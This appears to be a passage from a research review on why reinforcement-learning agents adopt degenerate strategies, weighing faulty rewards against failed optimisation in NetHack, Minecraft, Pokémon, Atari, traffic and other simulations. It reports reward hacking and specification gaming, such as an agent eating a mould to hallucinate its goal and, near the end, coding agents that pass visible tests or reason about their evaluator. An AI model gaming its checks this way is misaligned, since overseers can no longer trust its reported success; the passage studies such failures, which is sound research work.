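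The scores do not support that reading, because an ordinary win scores far more than camping. In a sample of 20,000 winning games by human players, the average score was 6.98 million. The best program in the competition had a median of 5,300, and the best neural program, which apparently kept to the first level, had about a third of that. Even the lowest possible winning score, 12,200, is more than twice the best program's median. The score does misrank some games, since one in 20 of the best program's Valkyries, a strong type of character, scored over 30,000 without winning, which is more than some very low-scoring wins.

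These figures come from games that people won, but a program that cannot win can only camp or go deeper and die. Ranking by the median makes camping more attractive. A player who won one game in a thousand and scored nothing in the other 999 would have a mean score of about 7,000 and a median of zero. Hambro and colleagues note that the competition gave teams a strong incentive to concentrate on their below-average characters, and staying on the top levels protects weak characters. It also seems to have starved many of them, because food runs out quickly there. Camping is then a local optimum. A weak player who goes a little deeper loses points, although much better play would score a thousand times as many.

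It is also unclear how much of the camping any agent learned. Hambro and colleagues say that agents were intentionally kept on the top levels. In the best neural program, hand-written rules decided when to explore, eat or fight, and the neural network learned only the fighting. If the programmers programmed it to stay on the top levels, the case shows people gaming a ranking and is not evidence about reinforcement learning. Hambro and colleagues therefore suggest repairing the ranking, perhaps by giving credit for achievements on the way to a win.

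In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on NetHack's score alone. It rushed down the dungeon, collecting points for new levels and gold before it was strong enough to survive there. They trained a second agent with the same algorithm but without the score. Its reward came from the language model Llama 2, which had compared pairs of the game's text messages, such as "The door opens.", and picked the one that suggested better play. This agent killed more monsters, survived longer and scored higher than the first.

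Both scores are available in this case, and they suggest that the problem was in training. The same algorithm could learn a higher-scoring policy, but it did not find one when learning from the score. This comparison is not conclusive, because the agents trained on discounted rewards and the discounted return might rank the two policies differently.

In the same experiment, the agent trained on the score killed its own pet in 99.4% of games. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from taking kills away from the player. The other agent killed its pet in only 33.4% of games and still scored more. This seemingly obvious incentive may be real, but an agent can evidently score more by playing well in other respects.

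### An agent that hallucinated its goal

Klissarov and colleagues also tried a much harder NetHack task. The agent receives 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down, and nothing before that. Agents trained on the task reward alone made no progress. When the researchers added the reward derived from Llama 2, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games but almost never left the first level.

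The agent, whose task was to find the Oracle, had learned to wait, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mould, a monster that causes hallucinations when eaten. It killed and ate the mould. Hallucinating characters see monsters as other creatures, so the agent then stood peacefully near a monster until it looked like the Oracle. The success check tested only whether a neighbouring character looked like the Oracle, so it marked the task complete.

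Klissarov and colleagues then measured how well the same method did at the intended task, a comparison that is rare in these reports. They changed the check so that finding the Oracle counted only if the agent was not hallucinating, and trained again. The agent still learned to find the real Oracle, but less often than the earlier agent had found the imaginary one. Finding either Oracle earns the same 50 points, so hallucinating earned more task reward than the best legitimate play this method produced. This supports a diagnosis of misspecification but doesn't quite prove it, because the hallucinating agent failed in about 70% of games. A player that reliably reached the real Oracle would have beaten it even under the faulty check.

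Another experiment kept the faulty check but reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without changing their meaning much. The agent trained on the resulting reward went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The loophole was open to three kinds of agent but only one exploited it, so what else an agent had learned determined whether it found the trick. Klissarov and colleagues call that agent's behaviour "misalignment by composition", because neither the task reward nor the language model's reward had led to the trick on its own. The language model's reward made the agent skilled enough to survive until it met the mould, and the task reward made eating it worthwhile.

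### Easy points and high returns

Dharna and colleagues retell a Minecraft case from OpenAI in which an agent learned to collect an easy reward that did not lead to a high return. OpenAI first trained a network to imitate human players from videos, then used reinforcement learning to reward the agent for obtaining certain items. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item seems to be in the inventory although the player never made it. The reward function counted these phantom items as real. The agent learned to "craft" this way, so it had no working crafting table and could not make even a wooden pickaxe.

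This is an optimisation failure caused by a flaw in the reward, although most people would call it reward hacking, and the agent did get a reward it had not earned. Dharna and colleagues add that an agent using the shortcut ends up with a much lower total than it would from intended play, because it can never reach the more valuable items. When OpenAI started from a network with extra training on the first minutes of human games, in which people reliably build crafting tables, the agent did not use the shortcut. The behaviour disappeared without a change to the reward, which fits this diagnosis. However, OpenAI's researchers offer their explanation of the cause as a hypothesis, and the retelling gives no totals.

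Pokémon Red is harder to judge. Players wander, talk and fight for tens of thousands of steps before they beat a gym leader and earn a badge, so rewarding badges alone gives an agent almost nothing to learn from. Peter Whidden, an independent researcher, therefore began with a reward for novelty. The training program stored shrunken screenshots and compared each new screen with the most similar ones. If none was close enough, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new screen.

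Rewarding the agent for new screens got it out of the starting room quickly. It then became stuck at a spot in the first town where animated water, flowers and people walking around kept combining at random into screens that counted as new. Whidden raised the threshold so that a screen had to differ more to earn a reward, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

Dharna and colleagues quote Whidden as saying that the flowers were "much easier to farm than continuing to the next town" and that watching them satisfied the objective better than setting out on a journey. The agent's behaviour supports the first claim, which is about learning. The second is about return, and nobody showed that watching the flowers yielded more reward over a whole game.

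Watching the flowers may well not have earned more reward than travelling would have. An agent can collect at most one new screen per step, so no journey could beat the flowers if they supplied one at nearly every step until the end of the episode. But the program stored every screen it had rewarded, so the supply had to shrink. If three people can each stand on ten squares, there are 1,000 arrangements, multiplied by a few phases of the water and flowers, and many of these would be too similar to count separately. The agent might exhaust them over tens of thousands of steps, while a traveller would find new scenery, people and flowers in every town. In that case the flower-watcher was stuck in a local optimum, because leaving meant giving up a steady reward before the next town began to supply one.

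The fix does not show whether the reward or the training was at fault, because raising the threshold changed the reward. It would have worked whether watching the flowers gave more reward than travelling or only gave it sooner. Whidden could have settled the question without further training by replaying the episodes of the agent that explored after the fix and counting its rewards under the old threshold, both with and without the training discount. If that agent earned more than the flower-watcher over the same number of steps, the fault lay in training.

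Later work on the game has run into similar trouble. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), including Whidden, trained an agent that beats the first gym leader and reaches Cerulean City, several hours into the game. They also found weaknesses in their shaped reward when they varied parts of the set-up. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report that agents still often repeat actions, spam menus or wander aimlessly. Menu spam presumably earns little under most rewards, which would make it a failure of training. But their system combines mechanisms against loops and spam with a denser reward, so its success would not show which of the two was needed.

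### Dull but winning tennis

The simulated tennis player from 2025 beat an evenly matched opponent in 98.2% of 500 matches. It answered about 94% of serves with a block and lobbed on 60 to 63% of its rally shots. *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* suggests, among other causes, a reward that penalises lost points more than it rewards won ones, but this does not match the published formulas. The agent receives −1 for a lost point, or −0.8 if it lost the point with an aggressive shot. It receives 1 for a won point plus various bonuses, including 0.4 for winning with an aggressive shot. It also receives 0.05 for every shot that keeps the rally going.

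The paper also lists how often each shot wins or loses the point in the simulator, which is enough for a rough comparison of returns. The estimates below assume that the agent repeats one kind of shot until the point ends. They leave out fatigue, discounting and the bonuses for long rallies and important points.

| Rally shot | Wins at once | Loses at once | Wins the point if repeated | Average reward per rally |
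|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 16% | 15% | 52% | 0.45 |
| Neutral | 9% | 7% | 56% | 0.39 |
| Defensive lob | 6% | 5% | 55% | 0.50 |

Lobbing earns the most because of the small reward for keeping the ball in play, which contributes 0.40 of the lob's 0.50 but only 0.11 of the aggressive shot's 0.45. The bonus of 0.4 for winning a rally of more than six shots would widen the gap. The reward function therefore seems to favour dull defence, mostly because it rewards long rallies. A reward for winning alone would not obviously produce more aggressive tennis, since repeated attacking wins the fewest points in this simulator. These results are calculated from the published formulas. The paper reports no measurements of an agent that plays aggressively throughout, and running one in the simulator would be a better test.

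Changes to the reward also count against the idea that harsh punishment caused the caution. An earlier version deducted 5 for each lost point, and the agent blocked 87% of returns. Vishnu Mohan, who built the system, cut the penalty to 1 and added the bonuses for attacking. The final agent blocks even more often, although its learning algorithm may have changed as well.

An agent that Mohan trained early on with a simpler algorithm lobbed on 75.5% of its shots and lost 99 of 100 matches. Its average return was −14, against 82 for the final agent. If both trained on the same reward in the same simulator, as the comparison implies, then heavy lobbing came from poor optimisation in the early agent and good optimisation in the final one. The early agent may have played in an older version of the simulator, though, because with the published probabilities even an agent that lobbed every rally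 ball should win more than half of its points, and so should not lose nearly every match.

### What the collections leave out

Two collections contain many of these stories. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by April 2020 from older lists and other researchers' contributions. *AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026, has only 26 but describes them at length, and in 16 of them the scientists involved give a first-hand account for the first time. This detail helps with diagnosis. For example, Foerster mentions that the StarCraft agents that ran away were trained without reward shaping, which lets readers ask whether running away earned more than fighting.

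The collections are not independent. Victoria Krakovna worked on both, and both include CoastRunners and a robot hand that fooled human judges by hovering between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp.

Retellings of these cases have also introduced errors. Dharna and colleagues describe CoastRunners as an Atari game, but OpenAI ran it through Universe, its own software for training agents on many kinds of programs. They also give the hallucinating NetHack agent a success rate of 40%, where Klissarov and colleagues report about 30%. Those errors are harmless, but others affect the diagnosis. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for hitting targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, which suggests that a designer could remove them and still have a reward for racing, but the game offered no such reward. The NetHack competition has also been retold as if the agents had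 learned a restriction that Hambro and colleagues call intentional.

Selection is a bigger problem. Krakovna and colleagues collect only specification gaming, so an agent that plays badly and also scores badly does not qualify. Dharna and colleagues collect surprises, including successes such as AlphaGo's Move 37, so not all of their 26 accounts are failures. They mostly leave out tests that researchers staged to provoke bad behaviour. Researchers are also more likely to report an agent that gets a high score by doing the wrong thing than one that stands in a corner and earns nothing, since the designer of the second agent just adjusts the settings and tries again. Both collections would therefore consist largely of misspecified rewards even if optimisation failures were ten times as common.

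For the same reason, neither can provide a failure rate. Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. Their examples show that it occurs in many fields and with many algorithms, but not how many training runs ended without it. The anecdote would be the same whether a loop appeared in one run out of 500 or in every run. The difference also matters for diagnosis, because if some runs with the same reward learn to play properly, their returns show how much reward proper play earns, a figure that is usually missing.

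That number would often be easy to get. OpenAI could have asked a skilled player to race CoastRunners for points, and the StarCraft team could have let the built-in AI fight a few hundred battles on the agents' side. Researchers rarely do this, probably because the behaviour looks so obviously wrong that they fix it and move on.

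## Games in which the best play is known

In some games, a later agent, a search program or simple arithmetic shows what return intended play would have earned under the same scoring rules. In several of these games, that return is far higher than that of the degenerate strategies agents settled on, so the reward cannot be what held those agents back.

### How learning settles on the worse strategy

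An untrained agent acting at random rarely produces a long run of correct moves. With 18 joystick actions, the chance of producing a particular sequence of ten is $18^{-10}$, about 3 in 10 trillion. Atari researchers often train for 200 million frames, which gives an agent that acts on every fifth frame 40 million decisions. If it made all of them at random, its chance of ever producing that sequence would be about 1 in 90,000. Many different sequences usually lead to the same place, which improves the odds, but they are reduced again because the agent follows its current policy most of the time.

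Defazio and Graepel (2014), in *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe how little occasional random actions achieve. In Space Invaders the player's ship moves only left and right, and single random moves mostly cancel out, so the ship very rarely crosses the screen. In Seaquest the submarine sometimes has to surface for air, and random actions never produced the full manoeuvre of surfacing and diving again. Repeating each random action for up to six steps gave mixed results.

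A smaller reward close by makes the best play even harder to learn. Suppose one path leads straight to a coin worth 2, and another leads to a prize worth 4, but only after nine further correct choices. A beginner gets each choice right half the time, so setting off towards the prize is worth $4/2^9 = 4/512$, or about 0.008, on average. Because the coin is worth 2, learning moves the agent away from the better path.

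Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes the far path and $q$ the probability that it gets each later choice right. Its expected return is

$$J = 2(1-p) + 4pq^9,$$

which rises with $p$ only if $4q^9 > 2$, that is, if $q$ is above 0.926. The agent would have to make each later choice correctly about 93% of the time before it had any reason to go that way, and it practises those choices only when it does go that way. While $q$ is still one half, an agent that picks the far path half the time reaches the prize once in 1,024 episodes. One that picks it 1% of the time gets there once in 51,200.

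The mistake then becomes hard to undo. Many algorithms adjust the policy directly and explore only through the policy's own randomness, which researchers measure by its entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$. At the fork, entropy falls from 0.69 when $p = 0.5$ to 0.06 when $p = 0.01$. Researchers speak of entropy collapse when this happens before the agent has found a good strategy. If the policy sets $p$ through a single adjustable number $\theta$ in the usual way, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the slope that learning follows is

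$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(4q^9 - 2).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when $p = 0.01$. So even if the agent mastered the nine later choices, it would start back towards the prize about 25 times more slowly than from even odds. Designers often add a small entropy bonus, which delays the collapse but does not make the prize easier to reach.

Poor credit assignment can have the same effect without a tempting coin. In the shooting game Zaxxon, according to Defazio and Graepel, the player dies after ten seconds with a score of zero unless the ship moves from its starting position on the left to the centre of the screen. At 12 actions a second, that is about 120 decisions after the start. In some runs of each of the six algorithms they looked at, the agent never learned to move to the centre, or learned to and later stopped. The agent did learn it in other runs with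 the same reward, so the failures came from training.

Skiing is harder still. The player races downhill through gates, each missed gate costs five seconds, and the only reward is a penalty for the total time, paid at the end. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, give the best possible score as −3,272, the average human score as −4,337 and the score of random play as −17,098. MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model of the game, scored −29,968. An existing agent called R2D2 passed the human score once the researchers raised its discount factor to 0.9999, although that setting made it unstable across the other games. (A low discount factor shrinks a penalty that arrives late, so part of the trouble here is a mismatch between the training objective and the score.)

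### Atari games in which doing nothing beat playing

The paper that introduced the Atari benchmark already contained evidence that the reward was not the cause of passive play. Bellemare and colleagues trained five versions of a simple learning agent for 5,000 episodes per game and compared them with trivial players, including one that repeats a single action throughout. In Tennis, Double Dunk (a basketball game) and Journey Escape (a game of dodging obstacles), the best of these did nothing and scored 0.

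In Tennis the learning agents scored −0.1 or −0.2, against −24 for random play, so they had almost stopped playing. In Double Dunk and Journey Escape they had not even learned to stop. They scored between −13 and −23 in Double Dunk, where four of the five did no better than random play. In Journey Escape the best agent lost 8,441 points.

Bellemare and colleagues also tested a search program that used the emulator to try out moves up to five seconds ahead. Under the same scoring rules, it scored 24.0 in Double Dunk and 7,683 in Journey Escape, so playing scored much higher than abstaining in both games. In Tennis it averaged only 2.8 over ten episodes, so the advantage of playing was less clear.

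Random play in Tennis loses far more points than it wins. Machado and colleagues describe the same problem in Pitfall, a jungle game in which the player hunts for treasure, and write that simple agents in both games learn that staying put is "myopically best". A Tennis agent that stops serving no longer plays the rallies from which it could learn to hit the ball back.

Machado and colleagues also show how reliably this happens. They trained Sarsa, a simple learner with hand-designed features, 24 times on each game. In Tennis it averaged −0.1 after both 10 million and 200 million frames, with almost no variation between runs. DQN, the neural network that first made Atari famous as a test for AI, averaged −23.9 over five runs. It lost nearly every point and would have scored about 24 points higher by standing still. The two agents therefore played badly in different ways under the same scoring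 rules.

Later agents mastered the game. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) introduced Ape-X, which plays 360 copies of a game at once. Each copy has its own rate of random actions, from 40% down to less than 0.1%, and all of them send their experiences to one learner, which most often replays those it predicted worst. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built Agent57, which trains 32 related policies. Each policy has its own discount factor and adds a different amount of reward for novelty to the game's reward. A controller chooses among the policies by their undiscounted game score.

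| Game | Random play | Sarsa | DQN | Ape-X | Agent57 | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | −23.8 | −0.1 | −23.9 | 23.9 | 23.8 | −8.3 |
| Double Dunk | −18.6 | −6.9 | −8.7 | 23.5 | 23.9 | −16.4 |
| Pitfall | −229 | 0.0 | −21 | −0.6 | 18,756 | 6,464 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 574 | 0 | 2,500 | 9,352 | 4,753 |

The test conditions differ, with shorter episodes for Sarsa and DQN and far more training for the two later agents, but these differences are tiny next to the gaps in Tennis. Winning a set without dropping a point scores 24, four points in each of six games. Ape-X comes within a tenth of a point of that, and it received no reward except the game's own points. (Its reward clipping changes nothing where each point counts as 1.)

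Discounting cannot explain why other agents stood still, either. A player that almost never loses a point gets almost only positive rewards, while one that stands still gets zero, so winning has the higher return at practically any discount factor. The agents that did not serve are therefore a clear case of optimisation failure. Agent57's score in Tennis is slightly weaker evidence, because it also trains on a novelty reward.

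Horgan and colleagues suggest that Ape-X escapes local optima because many players with different rates of random action find promising moves that a single player would miss. They tested part of this explanation on a few games. Performance improved steadily as they increased the number of players from 8 to 256, although the learner made no more updates. Storing each experience from 32 players eight times kept the data as fresh as with 256 players, but performance was lower. Using only six different rates of random action lowered performance only slightly. The amount of varied experience seems to matter more than the exact mix of rates, although these tests do not establish what made the difference in Tennis.

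The choice of which stored experiences an agent replays during training can affect how well it plays. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) compares two ways of making this choice without changing the reward. In Double Dunk, ranking experiences by how badly the agent had predicted them greatly improved performance, while the other method performed about as well as the baseline algorithm.

More capable agents do not always avoid degenerate strategies. MuZero scored 23.94 in Double Dunk but exactly 0.00 in Tennis and in Pitfall. The scores do not show how it played, but an agent that played real rallies in Tennis would be unlikely to average exactly zero. Its Tennis score still counts as better than human, because the average human in the comparison scored −8.3. Anyone who took that human as the standard of proper play would wrongly conclude that the reward favours refusing to serve.

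In Bowling, by contrast, the training objective is faulty. Toromanoff and colleagues pointed out that clipping cuts the large reward for strikes to 1. Ape-X trained on clipped rewards for 22.8 billion frames and scored 17.6, less than the 24.6 that Bellemare and colleagues measured for random play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists a score of 240 for Agent57, which compresses large values inside its learning rule instead of clipping rewards. Agent57 had reached only 34 after a billion frames, so a low score in Bowling can also come from too little training. But Ape-X trained on more than 20 times as many frames, and the same amount was enough to master Tennis.

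### Games built to mislead

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, tested agents on small games whose rewards lead learners away from the best strategy. For each game, they trained five agents for five million frames and then ran 150 evaluations. They used A2C, one of the two algorithms whose agents moved back and forth in Boat Race. They also ran the games with six planning programs, which can simulate the rules but have only 40 milliseconds per move. The planners' scores provide the returns needed for comparison with those of the A2C agents.

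| Game | A2C | Best planner |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, level 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| DeceptiCoins, level 2 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| DeceptiCoins, level 3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Flower | 229 | 605 |
| Invest | 70 | 190 |
| WaferThinMints | −6.2 | 8.8 |

DeceptiCoins turns the fork from the earlier calculation into a game. One path has coins nearby and the other has more coins further away, and the agent cannot leave a path once it has entered. The levels differ mainly in size. A2C found the better path quickly on the first level and took several times longer on the second. On the third it took the nearer coins, which gave half the score. Five of the six planners also scored 2 or less on that level, so the problem affects any method that cannot look far enough ahead.

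In Flower, training eventually made the agents worse. Seeds worth nothing grow into flowers worth up to 10 points, and a new seed starts growing after each harvest. At first the agents were slow to find the flowers, which gave the flowers time to grow, and scores rose as the agents learned where to go. Then the agents discovered a circuit through all the flowers and ran it faster and faster, until they were picking flowers that had barely grown, and their scores dropped and stayed down.

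An earlier version of the same agent earned more than the final one, so this comparison does not need a planner. Discounting is an unlikely explanation, since slow and fast circuits both bring in points steadily throughout the game. Each time the agent speeds up, it gets the next flower sooner, but the resulting loss of points is spread over all its later visits. Bontrager and colleagues suspect that some of the planners scored well only because they were also bad at collecting flowers.

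In Invest, the agent can hand points to three bankers, who return more after a delay. Green turns 3 points into 5 after 30 steps, Red turns 7 into 15 after 60, and Blue turns 5 into 10 after 90. Untrained agents bumped into all three by accident and scored fairly well. During training, they learned to avoid the immediate loss and stopped using Blue first, then Red, then Green. Eventually they went back to Green alone.

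In all five runs, the agents also walked to a far corner after investing with Green, waited there for the payout and walked back to invest again. Staying beside the banker would have let them reinvest sooner. The payout arrived at about the time they reached the corner, so they apparently learned that investing and then touching the corner produced points. Bontrager and colleagues compare this with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which repeated whatever they happened to be doing when food arrived.

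Bad optimisation explains only part of this behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.99, the usual default for A2C, an investment with Green is worth $-3 + 5 \times 0.99^{30} = 0.7$ points, one with Red 1.2 and one with Blue −1.0. Avoiding Blue was therefore correct under the training objective, even though Blue doubles the agent's money. Avoiding Red was a mistake with or without discounting.

The results on WaferThinMints are less conclusive. The agent earns a point for each of the first nine mints it eats, but the tenth kills it and loses it 20 points. A waiter keeps putting down mints and can box the agent in, so an agent that eats nine early may have to eat the tenth. The A2C agents averaged −6.2, worse than the zero or so they would have scored by eating nothing. But they were still improving when training stopped, so they may just have needed more time.

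### Montezuma's Revenge and finding the way back

In Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game most closely associated with exploration, an explorer has to cross a room full of hazards before earning any reward. Doing nothing scores zero, the same as random play. Machado and colleagues report that DQN occasionally found a reward by chance but never learned to collect it consistently. Bellemare and colleagues' search program scored zero because it searched only five seconds ahead, and the first reward takes longer than that to reach.

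One remedy is to reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agent57 gives one bonus for novelty within an episode, which fades quickly, and another for novelty across all of training, which fades slowly. It scored 9,352 points, nearly twice the average human score.

Such bonuses can themselves misspecify the goal. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues show this with an empty room of 15 by 15 squares containing a single coin. Touching the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode, so an agent that maximises novelty avoids the coin and visits all the other squares. Agent57's predecessor, Never Give Up, used one network to estimate values for both policies that seek novelty and policies that seek points. As the novelty reward grew, even the policies meant to collect points struggled to fetch the coin. The same thing seems to have happened in the Atari game Surround, where catching the opponent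 sends the player back to the start. Never Give Up played no better than random, but played almost perfectly once the researchers used a separate network for each kind of reward.

Bontrager and colleagues credit the solution of Montezuma's Revenge to forced exploration in Go-Explore, an algorithm that Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues published in 2019. Go-Explore addresses two weaknesses of novelty bonuses, which Ecoffet and colleagues call detachment and derailment. In detachment, an agent that explores the near ends of two corridors in turn uses up the bonus there, and then has no incentive to go back and explore the far end of either. In derailment, the agent tries to go back, but its own random actions can knock it off course. If the way back takes 100 precise moves and the agent acts randomly 5% of the time, it gets there without a random action in only $0.95^{100}$, or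 0.6%, of attempts.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It picks one, returns there by restoring a saved state of the emulator, then acts at random and adds any new places to the archive. Afterwards a neural network learns from the best routes, with some randomness added so that it cannot just memorise button presses. Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous best, and more than 650,000 when its designers built in knowledge of the game such as room numbers and keys. In Pitfall, with similar help, it averaged almost 60,000.

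Ordinary players cannot restore a saved state, so these results are not a fair comparison of learning algorithms. The returns are still comparable, because the final network plays the game from the beginning under the ordinary scoring rules. It scores far more than the agents that never left the first room.

### How often this happens

The deceptive games prove that a sound reward can lead to bad play, but not that it often does. Bontrager and colleagues say they designed the games for the algorithms. They also point out that unfair design is common in commercial games, especially those of the 8-bit era. Many strategy games contain similar elements, such as requiring players to spend resources early for a larger return later. But designers who want people to enjoy a game usually mark the better path, whereas DeceptiCoins puts the worse one next to the starting point.

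Atari games give a rougher estimate, but a less contrived one, because nobody designed them to defeat learning algorithms. R2D2 scored above the human benchmark in 52 of 57 games and MuZero in 51. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues observe that such agents often fail to learn anything in the remaining games. Agent57 later beat the benchmark in all 57, so better play would have earned a higher score in those games too. These results suggest that the strongest agents of 2018 and 2019 seriously failed to optimise in about one game in ten. The true figure was probably higher, since MuZero's score of zero in Tennis counts as beating the benchmark.

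People who trained agents at the time had a similar impression. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) wrote that "Reward hacking is the exception" and that agents much more commonly get stuck in poor local optima. Irpan, who worked on robotics, based this on experience and did not count cases, but it is still a useful counterweight to the published collections.

One of Irpan's examples is a simulated cheetah that was rewarded for moving forward and learned to do so on its back. Irpan guesses that it first found that falling forward beat standing still, and then that a burst of force produced a backflip, which earned a little more. On this account, it was by then landing on its back so consistently that pushing itself along from there was easier to learn than getting up and running. This is plausible, but the essay gives no scores for the two ways of moving, and the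 cartwheeling cheetah of 2021 shows that a natural gait need not earn the most. In another example, a robot arm meant to reach for a target spun at full speed instead. Its untrained network happened to produce extreme outputs, and stopping the spin would have taken several exploratory steps in a row.

Irpan also doubted that anyone would soon find a method of exploration that worked everywhere. Two years later Agent57 beat the human benchmark in all 57 Atari games with the same settings, though in Skiing it needed 78 billion frames to do so, or about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

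## Experiments that vary the agent, the horizon or the reward

A single training run doesn't show how a better agent would have played, or how the same agent would have played with a different reward. Researchers can find out by keeping the game fixed and changing only the agent or only the reward. Often the most informative change is to use a stronger optimiser. If a degenerate strategy is an optimisation failure, the stronger optimiser should replace it with proper play, as happened in Atari Tennis. It should keep the strategy or find a worse one if the reward is misspecified.

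Interpreting the result requires measuring both the written reward and the true reward, meaning some measure of what the designer wanted. If both rise with the stronger agent, the weaker agent was optimising poorly. If the written reward rises while the true reward falls, the written reward is higher for the worse behaviour. If the written reward stays level while the true reward falls, it does not distinguish good play from bad, as in Boat Race. If both fall, the supposedly stronger agent is a worse learner.

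The test can still mislead. In a hypothetical boat race, circling earns 50 points, racing properly earns 80 and a glitch that throws the boat through the scenery earns 120. A weak agent circles, a better one races and the best one uses the glitch. Someone who tested only the first two would conclude that the reward was sound. A tester could also wrongly blame the reward, because a middling agent may exploit a loophole that a stronger one gives up for something better. For example, StarCraft agents that farmed shields until time ran out would have earned more by farming for a while and then winning.

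A "stronger" agent can mean, for example, one with a larger network, more training or a longer horizon. A larger network sometimes learns worse, and a longer horizon changes the objective as well as the agent.

### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the test on nine proxy rewards in four simulated environments. They trained agents on the proxy alone and also measured the true reward.

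In the traffic environment, the agent controls the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers, where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In the COVID environment, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing each day in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose environment, it gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient every five minutes. The fourth environment is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the agent flies a plane along a river and shoots at enemies.

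| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the ramp | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
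| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival and penalises shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Counts health risk, not the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the number of parameters in the agent's network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these it dropped sharply at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call such a switch a phase transition.

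The clearest example is the highway ramp. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept their car stopped on the ramp.

An invented example shows why. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one wants to join. If it joins, all 21 slow from 30 to 27 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp, 20 cars drive at 30 and one at 0, which averages 28.6, so blocking the ramp earns a higher reward if the reward is average speed. Merging is better for average journey time. Over three kilometres, every journey takes 111 seconds if the car merges. If it is blocked, the other 20 journeys take 100 seconds, but that car is stuck until the simulation ends. If the simulation lasts ten minutes, the average journey is 124 seconds.

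Judged by the return comparison, the reward was misspecified for the small networks too. They merged because they failed to optimise it, which produced a better result for the designer.

The sizes involved were tiny. As an example of acceptable behaviour at the ramp, Pan and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of four units. They judged 7 of 23 networks trained on this proxy problematic. For the COVID proxy that ignores political cost, the acceptable example had two layers of 16 units, and 6 of 13 networks were problematic. (One of the researchers made these judgements by comparing true rewards, and they left out ambiguous cases.)

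A high correlation between proxy and true reward gave little protection against a fall in true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 episodes, once early in training and once at the agent's best proxy score. In most cases it was strongly positive both times, even where the true reward had fallen. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) explains how a good correlation can fail in the traffic case. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp permanently, so higher speeds mean shorter journeys in ordinary traffic, but the agent earns its extra reward in situations where they don't.

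Pan and colleagues varied three other kinds of capability, with less clear results. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that penalises jerky movement too little first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Yet they class this proxy as harmless in their overall results, which are based mainly on varying network size. Whether a proxy is classed as harmful can therefore depend on which capability the experimenter increases.

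The agent got finer control over acceleration in the traffic environment and more test results in the COVID environment. The true reward fell in both, though only slightly in the COVID case, while the proxy reward barely changed. The agents gained nothing on the proxy they were trained on, so the results look more like the tie in Boat Race than like a strong optimiser finding extra reward.

The count of five failures also depends on what you accept as the true reward. In the COVID case, larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because early restrictions may be unpopular. In the glucose case, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided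 visit pays for about 4,200 units. The safer treatment still cost more, but many patients would prefer it. The traffic cases are better evidence, because few people would defend leaving a driver stuck on the ramp.

Agents found a plainly degenerate strategy in one of the cases where the true reward did not fall. In this case, a Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving and for shooting little. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so both the proxy and the true reward rose. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start while the game kept running, which earned them a high proxy reward without moving. The trend across network sizes did not reveal this flaw in the proxy.

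### Stronger coding agents

Recent tests of this kind use language models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) finds a scale threshold in one environment, where visible hacking appears only in models that also show an ability to reason about the evaluator when probed directly. This threshold resembles the phase transitions, though in a very different kind of agent.

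In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see the tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that combined features. Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test. Stronger models, as ranked by a general-knowledge exam, did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between visible and hidden scores shrank, though it never reached zero.

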